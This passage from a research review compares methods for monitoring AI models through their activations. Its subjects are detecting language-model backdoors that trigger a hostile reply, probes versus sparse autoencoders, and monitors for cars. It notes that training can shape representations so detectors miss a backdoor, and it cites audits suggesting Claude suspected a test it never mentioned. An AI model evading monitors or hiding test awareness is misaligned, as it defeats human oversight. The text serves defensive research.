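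Suppose trusted answers depend on one weight, a, and a hidden rule depends on another, b. If the random changes to a and b are independent, the two losses have a correlation of zero. The loss on an answer that depends equally on both weights has a correlation of 0.71 with the loss on the trusted answers.

Keenan and colleagues argue that a hidden mechanism tends to depend on weights that can change without affecting normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary testing would probably reveal it. They confirmed this in an image network with about 12,500 weights, but the quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work was only 1.15. They say it remains to be shown whether the argument holds in larger models.

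They tested the method on language models with backdoors, hidden rules that change a model's behaviour when a trigger appears. One trigger was a special word in the prompt. The other was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In both cases the model then replied with the same hostile sentence. One of the rival detectors used a variational autoencoder fitted to activations. The AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B were:

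| Trigger and amount of fine-tuning | Variational autoencoder | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special word, 1,024 examples | 0.544 | 0.779 | 0.999 |
| Special word, 4,096 examples | 0.956 | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer, 16,384 examples | 0.454 | 0.554 | 0.982 |

The variational autoencoder worked well only when the trigger was simple and the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. Training can also shape a model's internal representations so that detectors miss the backdoor. On one model trained this way, the variational autoencoder's AUROC was 0.365, compared with 1.000 for functional attribution.

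None of this shows an advantage over a text reader. The only triggered prompts in the test were ones where the model gave the hostile reply, so searching for that reply would have caught every case. The quirky addition model is a better test because it answers only "True" or "False". Keenan and colleagues separated Alice from Bob perfectly on it, but with a version of the method that compares all the test inputs with one another. Their test questions were also no harder than the trusted ones, so the result isn't comparable with the EleutherAI averages.

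The method depends on the trusted examples being clean. In an image experiment, putting the backdoor's trigger in 5% of the trusted examples lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. The method also doesn't always outperform simpler detectors of unfamiliar inputs. When the ordinary data were small photographs, it scored 0.865 at detecting similar but unfamiliar images, while a detector based on distance to the nearest neighbours scored 0.906.

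Functional attribution takes much more compute than reading activations. On one high-end processor, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. At 12 seconds each, checking a million conversations would take 139 days. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a faster monitor first and running theirs only on the inputs it flags. Checking the 10,089 alarms in the opening example would take about 34 hours. The second check would be useful because its errors should be fairly independent of an activation-based monitor's, though Keenan and colleagues leave measuring this to future work. It can't catch harmful cases that the first monitor missed.

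### Cars and robots

Detection delay matters more when the studied model controls a machine. In 2020 Cai and Koutsoukos proposed a monitor for this setting based on a variational autoencoder and tested it in simulation on an emergency braking system and a self-driving car. Their autoencoder modelled the controller's inputs, such as camera images, not its activations.

An engineer can calibrate such a monitor on ordinary images held out from training. If 10 of 1,000 held-out images have a reconstruction error at least as large as a new image's, the new image is among the most unusual 1%. An alarm set at this threshold has a false-alarm rate of about 1% as long as ordinary images in use resemble the held-out ones. The calibration does not measure how many dangerous images the alarm will catch.

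Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high for video, because at 30 images a second it produces 18 false alarms a minute. Requiring three unusual images in a row cuts this to about one every nine hours, if the images are independent, but it also delays real alarms. A monitor that catches 90% of dangerous images needs 3.7 images on average to raise the alarm, and a car at 20 metres a second travels 2.5 metres in that time. If the monitor catches only half of them, it needs 14 images on average, and the car travels 9 metres.

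The real false-alarm rate would be higher because neighbouring images are not independent, and one odd shadow can make several in a row look unusual. An agent with a learned world model could instead score the difference between the observation it predicted and the one it received. But a large difference may only mean that a robot has entered an unfamiliar room, so engineers would still have to measure false alarms in the places where the robot will work.

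### Known problems with labelled examples

When a problem is known and labelled examples of it exist, probes are a direct alternative to latents. *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025), a study from OpenAI, compares the two on a version of GPT-4o. The monitors had to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews.

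The simplest monitor was a probe on the activation at a passage's last token. Prompted probing added a question to the end of the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and applied a probe to the model's activation just before it answered. The zero-shot monitor asked the same question without labelled examples and compared the model's scores for "Yes" and "No".

Tillman and Mossing trained the sparse autoencoder, which had about 512,000 latents, on 136 billion tokens and then fine-tuned it on conversations. For their monitor, they took each latent's highest value in the passage, selected the 1,000 latents whose averages differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a probe on those. On harassment, ten latents worked nearly as well as 1,000 when there were many labeled examples.

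The best choice depended on the available labels and compute:

| Monitor | Labels | Compute when in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot question | None | Another pass through GPT-4o | Strong baseline |
| Prompted probe | Few or many | Another pass through GPT-4o | Best with few labels |
| Sparse autoencoder probe | Many | A small addition | Similar to the prompted probe |
| Raw probe | Many | Almost none | Usually below the sparse autoencoder |

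Asking the question after the passage saves compute when there are several questions, because the passage only has to be processed once. For a 1,000-token conversation and ten 40-token questions, this takes 1,400 tokens of processing, compared with 10,400 if the conversation is repeated for every question.

All the probes did much better than the zero-shot question at detecting wrong factual answers. This is evidence that activations can help even when a capable text reader is available. But the reader was the same model that had given the answers, it could not reason before replying, and Tillman and Mossing put little effort into its prompt. They also mention that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly beat their best monitors on harassment and violence, although it was trained on a different and larger dataset.

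Tillman and Mossing trained monitors on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also tested a shift between single messages and longer conversations. When the sparse autoencoder matched the raw probe's accuracy on familiar inputs, it sometimes did worse than the raw probe on unfamiliar ones. The prompted probe did at least as well as the raw probe in every case. Combining prompts with the sparse autoencoder gave little further improvement.

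The harassment test contained only 373 harmless passages, far too few to measure false-alarm rates as low as live traffic requires. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on them, its true rate could be as high as 0.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 harmless passages with no false alarms.

### Do sparse autoencoders improve on plain probes?

A larger comparison found no consistent benefit from sparse autoencoder probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognising basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and sparse autoencoders from Gemma Scope. As an engineer might, they tried several methods, selected the best one on validation data and used it on new data. They measured whether adding sparse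 autoencoder probes to five ordinary methods improved the result.

With up to 1,024 training examples, the engineer would have picked a sparse autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected the latents to help more in difficult conditions, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful concepts might need less data. They tried training sets with as few as two examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, and labels that were wrong up to half the time. The latents gave no meaningful average gain in any of these conditions. A plain probe also generalised better when the language of the text changed or cartoon characters replaced historical figures.

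These probes used only the last token, which partly explains why their results differ from OpenAI's. Tillman and Mossing found that taking each latent's highest value across the passage was crucial to the sparse autoencoder's success. Doing the same made the raw probe worse, so their raw baseline also used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues also studied probes that use many tokens, and found that simpler methods without a sparse autoencoder could match its results. Some of the advantage in the OpenAI test may therefore come from using the whole passage rather than from the latents. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* describes a repeated pattern in which promising results for sparse autoencoders disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline.

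Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar failure in 2025. They trained monitors to detect harmful intent in users' prompts and tested them on prompts unlike the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and related work, the team deprioritized basic research on sparse autoencoders.

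The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that such tests are weak evidence of whether the latents describe a model well, because even a perfect breakdown of activations into readable concepts might not give a better classifier than a probe on the original vector. He thought the experiments mainly test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a clear gap was still a bad sign, since it suggested that the autoencoders had failed to find the right concept. The same person thought most good applications of autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

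Marks also suggested a fairer test, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a classifier may use. Kantamneni and colleagues tried something close to this, using a language model instead of people. One task was to detect the phrase "living room" when the language changed at test time. The model ranked eight latents by relevance, with one for mentions of living rooms first and one for scientific equipment last. Using only the top latent raised the AUROC by 0.024 on this task and by 0.052 on another. A third task seemed to need all eight. The gains are small, and on tasks chosen because the sparse autoencoder had done badly, but they come from interpreting the latents, which isn't possible with a plain probe.

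A latent variable model can be useful for discovery even if its latents are poor monitors, because a researcher who finds an unexpected latent can collect examples and train a probe on them. But the model must first have learned a latent for the feature. In a synthetic test described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance.

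People can name some other problems but can't easily label examples of them. Marks gives the example of a model that tells people what they believe is correct instead of what it believes. If the two beliefs always match in the labelled data, a probe can't learn to tell them apart. Latents might help someone separate them without new labels, but none of the comparisons above tested this.

### What activations add to the text

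A monitor can use the text and the activations together, so the useful comparison is between text alone and text plus activations. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) measured this difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. In one task, the models had to recall the identifier of a cybersecurity weakness or attack technique, and the monitor had to detect invented identifiers. In the other, the monitor had to detect wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity.

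Their output-side baseline was much stronger than a simple confidence score. It combined the answer, its length and format, the wording of the response, the prompt, the probabilities of the generated tokens and the agreement between repeated answers. They trained a classifier on each kind of information and another to combine the scores. Adding activations meant adding one more score, from a classifier on a layer about 70% of the way through the model. The AUROCs were:

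| Task and model | Output side | Activations alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.978 | 0.993 |
| Identifiers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |

Adding activations improved results by about 0.004 on identifiers and 0.03 to 0.04 on multiple choice. Qwen's identifier result uses activations from a separate statement about whether each identifier exists. With activations from the original answer, the gain was 0.0016. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the output baseline includes the full response. Without the full response, the gain from activations was 0.060 instead of 0.039, because the weaker baseline missed information that was in the text.

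Small gains near the top of the scale can still be useful. On identifiers, using activations reduced the share of pairs that Qwen's monitor ranked in the wrong order from about 1.1% to 0.7%, or by more than a third. For Llama's multiple-choice answers, the share fell from 23% to 19%, or by about a sixth. Li and colleagues did not measure either gain at a fixed false-alarm rate.

The strong text baseline for identifiers may also be hard to reproduce elsewhere. For Qwen, the identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983, but the same identifiers could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could do well by learning which ones were fake. Li and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how well the classifier would handle new identifiers. The baseline also needs repeated answers to the same question, which take more compute than reading activations from a single answer.

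The classifiers in this study used raw activations, and a latent variable model might have made the information in those activations easier to use. Li and colleagues tried several more flexible classifiers on Qwen's activations, and none did better than the simple one on multiple-choice questions. Their result is also specific to factual errors, which often leave signs in the wording or in the agreement between answers. Activations could add much more when the text has no such signs, as in the audits where natural language autoencoders suggested that Claude suspected a test it never mentioned.
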